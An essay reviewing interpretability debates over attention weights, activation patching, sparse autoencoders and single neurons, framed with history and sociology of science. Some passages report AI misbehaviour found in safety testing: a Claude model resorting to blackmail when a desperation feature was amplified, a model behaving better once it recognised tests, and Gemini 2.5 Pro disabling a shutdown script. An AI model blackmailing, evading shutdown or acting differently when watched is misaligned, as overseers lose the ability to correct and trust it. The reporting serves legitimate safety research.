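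Neither expectation held up well. On a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37. In a simpler network, which did not mix information between words before averaging, it was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights in trained networks. For one negative review, they found weights that favoured "was" instead of "waste", and the output stayed at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible.

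For example, suppose the network has already processed the whole review when it takes the average, so that its representations of "waste" and "was" both reflect the review's tone and equal −4. The average is then −4 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Jain and Wallace suspected something like this, because each word's representation in these networks can depend on all the other words.

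Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter first replied in a blog post. Jain and Wallace revised their paper to address some of its points, and Wiegreffe and Pinter then responded to the revised version in a full paper, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted the evidence about correlations and concentrated on the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had produced these separately for each review, by random shuffling or an automated search, although a network learns its attention together with everything else. The reviews averaged 179 words and the prediction was a single number, so unsurprisingly some other set of weights gave the same result.

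Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention. They forced the networks to weight every word equally, and on two sets of news articles the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped both sets because attention can hardly explain a network's answers if the network does almost as well without it.

They then trained new networks to make the same predictions as the originals while attending to different words. On film reviews, one network scored 0.906, about the same as the original, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a measure with a maximum of about 0.69. So the alternatives Jain and Wallace described exist even when a network has to learn them, but they are less extreme.

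In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that looked at each word separately:

| Source of the weights | F1 score on film reviews | F1 score on diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights were the most useful on both, so they do contain information about which words matter. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the original.

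The papers contradict each other far less than their titles do, and much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a faithful explanation from a plausible one, which only has to give a sensible account of the decision. Finding a second explanation does not refute the first if both only have to be plausible. They accept that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense for faithful explanations, and they say their own results should worry anyone who wants attention to give one true account. Jain and Wallace had made clear that they meant faithful explanations and had admitted that a prediction might have several valid ones.

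Wiegreffe and Pinter also had a real disagreement with Jain and Wallace about method. Wiegreffe and Pinter seem to have had the stronger argument, because weights that no trained network would produce are poor evidence about trained networks. But Jain and Wallace's practical warning against reading attention weights as the reason for a prediction survived the criticism.

Later researchers mostly changed the question. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes that people who want faithful importance scores for input words concentrate on saliency methods, which are already designed to produce them. These methods were not clearly safer, given how some saliency maps had behaved on randomised networks. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, looked at tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance, and tested whether it increased people's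 trust in and reliance on a model. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. This was a third meaning of "explanation", because people can trust a false explanation and distrust a true one.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) calls the early reading of attention as "importance" ill-defined, which seems right. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a survey from the same year, predicted that the debate would not end soon. In McMullin's terms, the large question looks closer to being abandoned than resolved. The exchange did resolve a smaller question, since both sides agree that a network can reach the same prediction with quite different attention.

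### An illusion, or a fact about geometry

The other exchange was about patching. A researcher can replace a layer's activations along a single direction instead of replacing all of them. Distributed alignment search finds a suitable direction by training it until the patch changes the model's answer in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can succeed by making the network do something it never normally does. They had published an earlier version of the argument on LessWrong.

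They illustrated the problem with a network that copies a number. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and calculates

output = 0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value

Only the third value carries the number to the output. The first also equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from the input 5.

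| Run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, third value patched | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the first and second values together | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch moves the first two values by equal amounts because its direction points equally along both. The ignored value differs between the two inputs, and that difference causes the patch to switch on the value that is normally zero. Someone who saw only the output would think this direction carried the number, although the third value has not changed.

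Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on the task of choosing between two names. They studied a layer of neurons that earlier researchers had thought unimportant for the task. Patching all the neurons in the layer made the model's preference for the right name about 8% stronger, but patching one trained direction among them cut that preference by 46.7%. At least three quarters of the layer's dimensions have no effect on its output, and when the team removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the cut shrank to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the main stream of activations that passes between layers cut the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the same removal. The team accepted this direction as one the model really uses.

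Two months later, the researchers who had developed the search method responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one that studied group networks). Using Makelov et al.'s own small network, they applied the removal test to the third value, which everyone agreed was the right one. The patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so by this test the right direction was an illusion too.

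The figure of 1.8 depends on a choice of scale. Removing the ignored part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues used the shortened version in their calculation. If a researcher first rescales it to length 1, as the usual patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the drop larger, but in this network it removes the drop completely. The suspect direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test cannot tell the two directions apart in so small a network. Makelov and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that the labels were artificial here, since a rotation of the hidden values makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one.

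The evidence from GPT-2 therefore matters more, and the two teams hardly disagreed about the measurements. Makelov and colleagues' patches changed the model's answer 74.8% of the time in the main stream and 4.2% of the time in the layer of neurons. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got about 70% and 4%. They took the 4% to mean that the search had found nothing. They also distrusted measuring a patch's effect as a percentage change in the model's preference for the right name. If the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has roughly halved, but the model still gives the same answer.

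Makelov and colleagues used the percentages because several parts of a model usually share a job, so three parts that each removed half the preference would together change the answer. This seems reasonable. Patching one direction had a large effect in a layer where patching everything had a small opposite effect, and that needs explaining even if few answers changed.

Wu and colleagues were more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall. For each pair of facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained a direction to make the model give one fact's answer in place of the other's, and tested it on the same pair. A search with that much freedom will nearly always succeed, and the direction would probably fail on any other fact.

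The critics conceded the main mathematical point, that such directions will be common in real models, but they called this a fact about the geometry of activations and rejected the word "illusion". They also thanked all three original authors for feedback. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) suggest that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, which is close to the critics' complaint. Atticus Geiger, who had signed the reply, co-wrote the conference version.

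After the exchange, both teams wanted more evidence than a successful patch on the training examples. They still disagreed about whether an explanation of how a network works should include a route that the network could use but normally doesn't, and more patching would not answer that question.

### How much checking comes before publication

Physicists have also disagreed about how early to publish. In a 1998 article, Collins compared groups searching for gravitational waves with newer, much colder bars than Weber's. An Italian group was willing to publish suggestive coincidences and let other physicists work out what they meant. Collins called this an open evidential culture. American groups tended towards a closed one, in which a laboratory takes responsibility for a result and doesn't publish until it is fairly sure. An open culture produces more false alarms, but a closed one may leave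 a real but weak signal unpublished.

Experimenters have no formal rule for deciding when they have checked enough. The historian Peter Galison, in *How Experiments End* (1987), described stopping as a judgment that the result will survive criticism. In one of his cases, from 1973, some of the physicists studying neutrino collisions at Fermilab doubted an apparent new effect. They spent months looking for a mundane cause and accepted the effect when they could not eliminate it.

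The Transformer Circuits updates belong to an open culture. One argument for working openly is that nobody yet knows what to measure. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) makes a version of this argument. It complains that researchers often define a metric and measure it with great care, but never establish that it tracks the property they are interested in. It calls this "Cargo-Cult Science", after the physicist Richard Feynman's phrase for work that only looks scientific. In an example from Olah and Jermyn's own team, summary statistics favoured a new way of training SAEs, until the team looked at the features and realised that the statistics were misleading.

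Olah and Jermyn put more trust in what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so intricate that it cannot be noise or a product of the instrument. Their model is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells, which nobody needed a significance test to believe because no flaw in a lens could have produced such a pattern.

Chanin's audit of SAE scores supports the complaint about metrics, but the proposed alternative, judging a finding by its striking structure, is harder to rely on. Mesosomes were intricate too, and biologists eventually concluded that their own chemicals had produced them. Olah and Jermyn recognize this danger with saliency maps, whose striking structure may come from the photograph and not from the network, and they warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work. To use their test, a researcher has to know every other possible source of the structure.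 Heap and colleagues' random networks show how easily people can miss one, since much of the structure came from the text itself. A striking pattern is worth sharing with colleagues early, but it still needs checking.

### Who belongs to the core set

In an open culture, somebody else has to do the judging. Collins thought that in practice this falls to the core set, partly because only its members know whom to take seriously. He gives an example in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). In 1996 Weber published a paper linking his old detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists in the field about it and found that he was the only person who had read it. The specialists had ignored it because of what they knew about Weber. To an outsider it looked like work that might win a Nobel Prize, and in 2015 it still passed a preprint server's automatic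 screening.

Collins also tested how well other people can recognise expertise. He and three groups answered eight questions about gravitational waves, and several panels marked each set of answers out of 32 without knowing who had written it.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational wave physicists | Marked by social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Other physicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
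| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |

<br>

The groups had only two or three members each, so the exact scores mean little. But the specialists clearly separated their own group and Collins from everyone else, and the social scientists did not. If the same is true of interpretability, a forum post's vote count is weak evidence of whether the post is right, unless most of the voters know the subject well.

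For small public models, interpretability has a fairly open core set. Anyone with a modest computer can join, and people move between sides. Neel Nanda helped write the first account of the group networks, encouraged the team that attacked it, and then co-wrote the paper on patching illusions.

For the largest models, the core set is much smaller, because only the developers have the weights. In the June 2026 update, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme described a new type of SAE that they had trained on Qwen 2.5, a public model, with a public collection of chats, so a sceptic can repeat the work. But in the May update, the company's researchers reported that when they strengthened a feature connected with desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, one of their own models, it resorted to blackmail in a test scenario that it normally refuses to take part in. A sceptic outside the company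 cannot check this without access to the model's internals. Publishing early leaves the community to judge the findings, but most of the community cannot test this one.

LIGO had a similar problem in 2015, since nobody outside the collaboration had a detector that could confirm its signal. It partly made up for this by challenging its own work, including through blind injections and an independent committee. Its members also came from many universities, whereas a company's researchers all depend on the same employer. A company could come closer to LIGO's position by letting outside critics run their own tests on its models.

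### A conference track for refutations

Even a sound criticism may never reach the people who read the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the big machine learning conferences have no editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction. *Doc2Vec*, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had looked good only because the method it was compared with was badly tuned. He reported this on Twitter but never wrote it up, because he thought the field would not value such a paper.

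They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences, with its own standards for reviewers. A submission would have to be correct, constructive and about something important in the work it criticises. The criticised authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, had earlier created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks because its ordinary reviewing gave people too little reason to work on them.

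The track would cover more than failed replications. Several prominent papers, one of them in *Nature*, had reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position develop representations like those in mammals' brains. Schaeffer and others argued that the researchers' design choices had in effect built in these representations. Rerunning the original code would not have exposed this problem, because the results were real and only the conclusion was in doubt.

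Schaeffer and colleagues discuss the objections that the main tracks already accept some strong critiques, that a special track might attract petty or personal attacks, and that a refutation can itself be wrong. On the last point, they mention a team that had to revise its claims after finding errors in its own experiments. They answer that careful reviewing and a right of reply would reduce these risks. But they also say that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025 and that conferences are short of qualified reviewers, and the new track would need reviewers too. Linking critiques to the papers they criticise seems the stronger part of the proposal, because it would take little effort and would directly address the problem that readers never see corrections.

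NeurIPS accepted the proposal as a position paper in 2025, as its proceedings show, but no major conference seems to have created the proposed track by early December 2026. The closest substitute is probably to publish a critique in a journal and then present it at a conference. NeurIPS (2026) announced that 88 journal papers would appear at that year's conference, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which invites reproducibility studies. Even then, the original paper carries no notice of the criticism.

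The exchanges over attention and patching worked without a formal track for rebuttals. Jain and Wallace revised their paper after a blog post, and one of Makelov's critics became a co-author. In both cases the original authors wanted to engage, and a formal track would matter most when authors do not.

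## Settling a dispute by usefulness, or dropping it

The exchanges over attention and patching were about what is true of a network. Researchers can also ask what a finding lets them do, and two well-known arguments about science give the answer a lot of weight. Hacking thought that scientists are entitled to believe in whatever they can reliably manipulate. The sociologist Andrew Pickering argued that physicists accepted one famous discovery because it gave them fruitful work to do.

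### Electrons and neutral currents

Hacking's best-known example, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), is a search for free quarks, which would carry a third or two thirds of an electron's charge. Physicists suspended a tiny niobium ball and adjusted its charge by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". A physicist who uses electrons to investigate something else needs to be confident in what they will do, but doesn't need a final theory of them.

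Hacking's argument supports belief in the electrons but not in whatever the physicists used them to find. William Fairbank's group reported fractional charges from such experiments, while Giacomo Morpurgo, using a different apparatus, found none. The two results cannot both be right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Hacking did not extend the argument to theories either. In 1992 he wrote that when laboratory science works in the outside world, "it is not the truth of anything" that explains the success.

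Pickering's case is the weak neutral current, a way for neutrinos to interact with matter. In these experiments, a neutrino that hit an atomic nucleus usually turned into a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In a neutral-current event, the neutrino bounces off and escapes, so no muon appears. Physicists at Fermilab spent months in 1973 trying to explain this effect away. Pickering wrote that they accepted it because they could "ply their trade more profitably" in a world where it was real. He also thought scientific communities tend to reject data that conflict with their existing commitments.

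Franklin objects that the two motives can conflict, because overthrowing an accepted theory sometimes creates more work than keeping it. One of his examples is the discovery that some processes distinguish left from right, which contradicted what physicists had believed.

Physicists also had evidence for neutral currents. The main worry in the Gargamelle experiment at CERN was that stray neutrons had caused the events without muons. A single photograph of a neutrino striking an electron persuaded some members of the team. Others relied more on the positions of the events in the detector, which did not match the pattern expected from neutrons. David Cline, who worked on the Fermilab experiment, wrote, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away."

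The evidence better supports Pickering's claim about what physicists chose to look for. One of the experiments originally recorded an event only if it contained a muon, so it could not have detected neutral currents. The team changed the design only after others had stressed the search's theoretical importance. The prospect of useful work led physicists to look for neutral currents, but it did not guarantee that they would find them.

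### How memory transfer faded

Scientists can also stop working on a claim without agreeing that it was false. In the 1950s the psychologist James McConnell reported that he had trained flatworms to react to a light by pairing it with an electric shock. In 1962 he reported that untrained worms reacted more often after eating chopped-up trained ones, as if the memory had been transferred. He suspected that RNA carried it.

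Some laboratories could not train flatworms reliably, and some critics thought the shocks had made the worms generally excitable without teaching them anything. McConnell replied that handling flatworms took skill and that many small details could spoil the training. The sociologist G. D. L. Travis, who published a study of the dispute in 1981, described a circle much like the one Collins had found in physics, in which scientists judged an experimenter's competence partly by whether the worms learned.

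Other researchers tried to transfer memories between rats by injecting brain extracts. Twenty-three scientists jointly reported in 1966 that they could not reproduce one such result, but supporters could still point to positive experiments elsewhere. Interest fell during the 1970s as the main advocates lost credibility or died, and other problems seemed more promising. In *The Golem* (1993), Collins and Trevor Pinch concluded that nobody had quite disproved memory transfer.

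In McMullin's terms, this was mostly abandonment, and it left open whether flatworms store any memory outside the brain. In 2013 Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin reported that trained flatworms whose heads had been cut off and regrown relearned faster than untrained ones. The result suggests that flatworms may store some memory outside the brain, as McConnell had also claimed, but it is not evidence about whether they can gain memories by eating trained worms.

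### Sparse autoencoders as tools

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against, and SAEs with random parts score surprisingly well on several standard tests. So around 2025, several teams started asking whether SAEs were useful.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if SAEs advance understanding, they should improve performance on a real task that is hard to fake. They chose probing and collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. They fitted ordinary probes to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using five standard methods. They also fitted probes to a small number of SAE features, usually the 16 or 128 whose activations differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

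Picking the best SAE after seeing the test results would have biased the comparison in favor of SAEs, so the team chose methods as a practitioner would. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. They did this first with only the ordinary methods and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of training data, the team selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

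The team had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a probe using a few meaningful features might be harder to mislead. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and corrupted up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed in kind from the training data, for example when cartoon characters replaced historical figures. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), the team called these results "substantially more negative" than its earlier ones. A score based on the same 113 datasets later did best in Chanin's audit, so the measurement looks fairly sound.

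Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested SAEs on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. Several of them had earlier written the reply to Makelov and colleagues about patching. They took 500 concepts from published lists of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs if anything. To steer with a feature, they added its direction to the activations while the model answered an unrelated request. A second language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f), and they combined the ratings as

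score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. The averages over two models and two layers of each were:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
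| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs were far behind simple prompting at steering. Using labelled examples to choose the feature made SAEs much better at detection, though only about as good as counting words (0.914), and did not improve their steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor feature descriptions explained part of the result. An automatic process had generated the published descriptions, and it tended to capture single words and miss more abstract ideas.

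Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that the probes had not seen. Some test examples were harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

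An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 out of a perfect 1 on the new examples. A probe that used one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of examples but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when the team gave it the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, which suggests that the SAEs lost relevant information.

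SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so one of the features that best separated them from the harmful prompts was one that responded to question marks. The team corrected the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too.

The team gave SAE research lower priority partly because of these results. It also cited negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and others, and argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, people should have found more tasks on which they beat simple methods. It speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but it did not think them useless and did not rule out returning to them.

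### Whether the tests were fair

Sam Marks, who led the first of the auditing games described earlier, objected in the comments on DeepMind's post. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into the model's concepts might not produce better probes. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts.

How much the failure should count against SAEs depends on who is right about this. Suppose someone gives even odds that an SAE has found a model's real features. If a correct SAE would have an 80% chance of succeeding at the task and an incorrect one 10%, a failure lowers their belief from 0.5 to

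(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

But if a correct SAE had only a 30% chance of succeeding, the same failure lowers the probability that the SAE is correct to about 0.44. Smith and colleagues had become unsure whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could hardly have beaten it, although the team said that coming close would have been encouraging.

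Another commenter suggested that the model may have a concept of harmful intent that differs slightly from people's. If so, an SAE that correctly found the model's concept would score worse against labels written by people. The commenter proposed testing whether SAE features predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. This seems a fairer test of whether the features are the model's own.

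A different defence accepts the negative results but limits their scope. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that in probing and steering the researcher supplies the concept. In other tasks the researcher hopes to discover the concept, such as an unsuspected factor that predicts patients' health or biases a model's decisions. They argue that SAEs are powerful for discovering concepts, and that failures at probing and steering are no reason to give up on them.

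DeepMind's discovery about question marks is a small example in their favour. But SAEs need to find things that simpler methods miss, and there is little evidence that they do. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly. Marks acknowledged that a simple search of the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in his own auditing game. In *AuditBench*, the AI agent did best with tools that did not look inside the model. It often used its tools badly, so the question remains open. Still, such blind searches come closest to testing what Peng and colleagues claim.

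The strongest reply to *AxBench* was *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026). Jørgensen and Hansen first repeated the *AxBench* test with 100 randomly chosen features and their published labels, and got similar results. They then changed how they selected and labelled features, looking for ones whose activity matched the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They removed rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches from each site.

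On several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on the same model and SAEs scored less than 0.2. Prompting still worked better. The features also did better than random ones when the team kept the published labels, so the improvement came partly from choosing better features.

The comparison favours SAEs in some respects. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from *AxBench* and did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature and believed that Wu and colleagues had used one for all, but *AxBench* describes choosing it separately for each concept. They also noticed that the language model judging the answers sometimes gave a zero to ones that clearly contained the concept, so the measure of usefulness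 needs checking too.

The result still shows that some SAE features steer much better than the average in *AxBench* suggested. But finding them took labelled data, and a researcher with labelled data could use a simpler method. This weakens the main practical argument for SAEs, that nobody has to know the concepts beforehand.

### Practical goals and full understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team turned its change of direction into a general programme with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends giving up complete reverse engineering as the main goal. It advises researchers to choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a "proxy task" that can measure progress on today's models, and then try the simplest methods first. The team wrote that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether SAEs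 could deliver what it wanted, because it had measured how accurately they reproduced activations without knowing how accurate they needed to be.

Its main example comes from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model no longer misbehaved at all in existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers took the model's activations and subtracted a direction associated with being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Without looking inside the model, DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and told it that shutdown did. It then always complied.

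Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the older goal of full understanding. Gao, who works at OpenAI, compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who do not know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working, and that future models may differ greatly from today's.

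Gao disputes that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so there is plenty of room to improve. As an example of progress, he cites new networks that his team trained to have very few connections. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. In the new networks, his team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these networks were built to be readable, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing ones.

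A critic replied in the comments that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that if Gao would accept an approximate understanding, his programme was hardly different from the pragmatic one. The two camps are closer than their titles suggest, because DeepMind counts predicting a model's behaviour as a proxy task, and a researcher can pass that test by understanding the model. They differ more over how long to wait for results. DeepMind wants work to produce useful results within about ten years and thinks ambitious projects should also show success on tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that under this rule the work that survives will be whatever beats simple methods, whether or not it produces understanding.

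### Useful but false, true but useless

People have often done useful things for mistaken reasons. Many Victorians blamed cholera on foul air, and this was one reason London built better sewers. The sewers did reduce cholera, but they did so by keeping sewage out of the drinking water.

Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries a similar risk. The added misbehaviour may be what the model would do if it believed the situation was real, or a side effect of altering its activations. DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also reports that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without making it resort to blackmail. The researchers used a direction much as Hacking's physicists used electrons, as a tool for finding out something else. The physicists could separately check how electrons changed the charge on a ball,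 but nobody has an equally good check on what a direction does to a model's beliefs.

*AxBench* measured the same gap. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so two people who judged a probe's direction by different tasks would disagree about whether it had captured the concept. Both tasks reveal something about the direction, but neither shows whether the network itself uses it.

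A true account can also be useless. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues explained the group networks well enough to support a proof of accuracy, but nobody needs a neural network to combine rearrangements of five objects. Even a perfect account of a network's features may add nothing when a simple probe already solves the problem.

Usefulness is therefore better evidence when a task would be hard to do without a correct account. One example is predicting how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation, if simpler methods have failed to do so. Success at steering a model towards baseball is weaker evidence, because a written instruction does that better.

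### Whether the SAE dispute has ended

Researchers who disagreed about the value of SAEs have largely resolved one part of the dispute. They came to accept much the same measurements, which show that the SAEs of 2024 and 2025 did no better than simpler methods for concepts people can already name. Peng and colleagues based their defence of SAEs on the possibility that this was true, and Jørgensen and Hansen still found prompting better.

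DeepMind's decision did not close the rest of the dispute in McMullin's sense, because one team cannot stop others from continuing. The team's opinion counted for a lot, since both *AxBench* and Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs it had released. But Jørgensen and Hansen were still defending SAEs in May 2026, and researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme described a new type of SAE the following month.

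DeepMind's team has come closest to abandoning the question of whether features are the network's own units. In March 2025 the team wrote that it was unclear whether "true concepts" exist inside a model, then turned to work that does not depend on the answer. This resembles Pinch and Bijker's closure by redefinition, in which people settle a different question from the one they began with. If most other groups do the same, the original question could fade as memory transfer did, although anyone who returned to it would have a much better starting point in DeepMind's published tests.

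## The reopened dispute over whether single neurons are readable

Interpretability researchers turned to SAEs because they had mostly concluded that a network's own neurons were unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence, some of which he had produced. If he is right, researchers have spent several years improving a tool for a problem that was much smaller than they thought.

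### How neurons came to seem unreadable

The most famous piece of evidence is the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1. Hardly any neurons in that network's last layer seemed to make sense, which is stronger evidence than one odd neuron. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the network that suggested why. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature as a combination of dog neurons, which later neurons read back out. Their 2020 article presented the circuit as an example of superposition.

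Polysemantic neurons are something researchers observe, while superposition is a hypothesis that might explain them, a distinction that the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* insists on. Bricken and colleagues showed that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own word. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the network predicts that word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is

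¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for two of the four kinds, the network always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Any two kinds of text would do equally well, so the mixture can be arbitrary.

Two measurements from 2023 seemed to confirm that single neurons were a poor unit for interpretation. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer language model were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used language models to describe an older model's neurons and then predict the neurons' activity from those descriptions. By the project's most generous measure, this worked for about 1.7% of neurons.

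Some researchers kept studying neurons, but most new tools used SAE features or other learned directions. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson) still stated as background that neurons are polysemantic and that models use superposition. Yet according to Cammarata, nobody had published a second circuit like the one with the cars and dogs.

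### Measuring neurons in the right place

Part of the case against neurons turned out to depend on where researchers had measured them. In November 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that circuits made of neurons could be small and still reproduce a model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Arora and Wu had also led *AxBench*, the study in which SAEs steered models badly.

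Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. The block multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix of weights and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each number in the block's output therefore mixes contributions from all its neurons. Earlier researchers had compared SAE features with these outputs, but Arora and colleagues used the activations before they were mixed.

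They tested both on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top few, and set the rest to their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead with nothing kept) / (lead in the full model − lead with nothing kept)

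where the lead is how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. If the full model's lead is 4, the circuit's is 3.8 and the lead with nothing kept is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also removed the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared.

Circuits of activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output numbers, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by estimating each neuron's effect with RelP instead of Integrated Gradients, which is noisy in deep networks. RelP replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results. The researchers used RelP only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model, so errors in the approximation could not inflate the scores.

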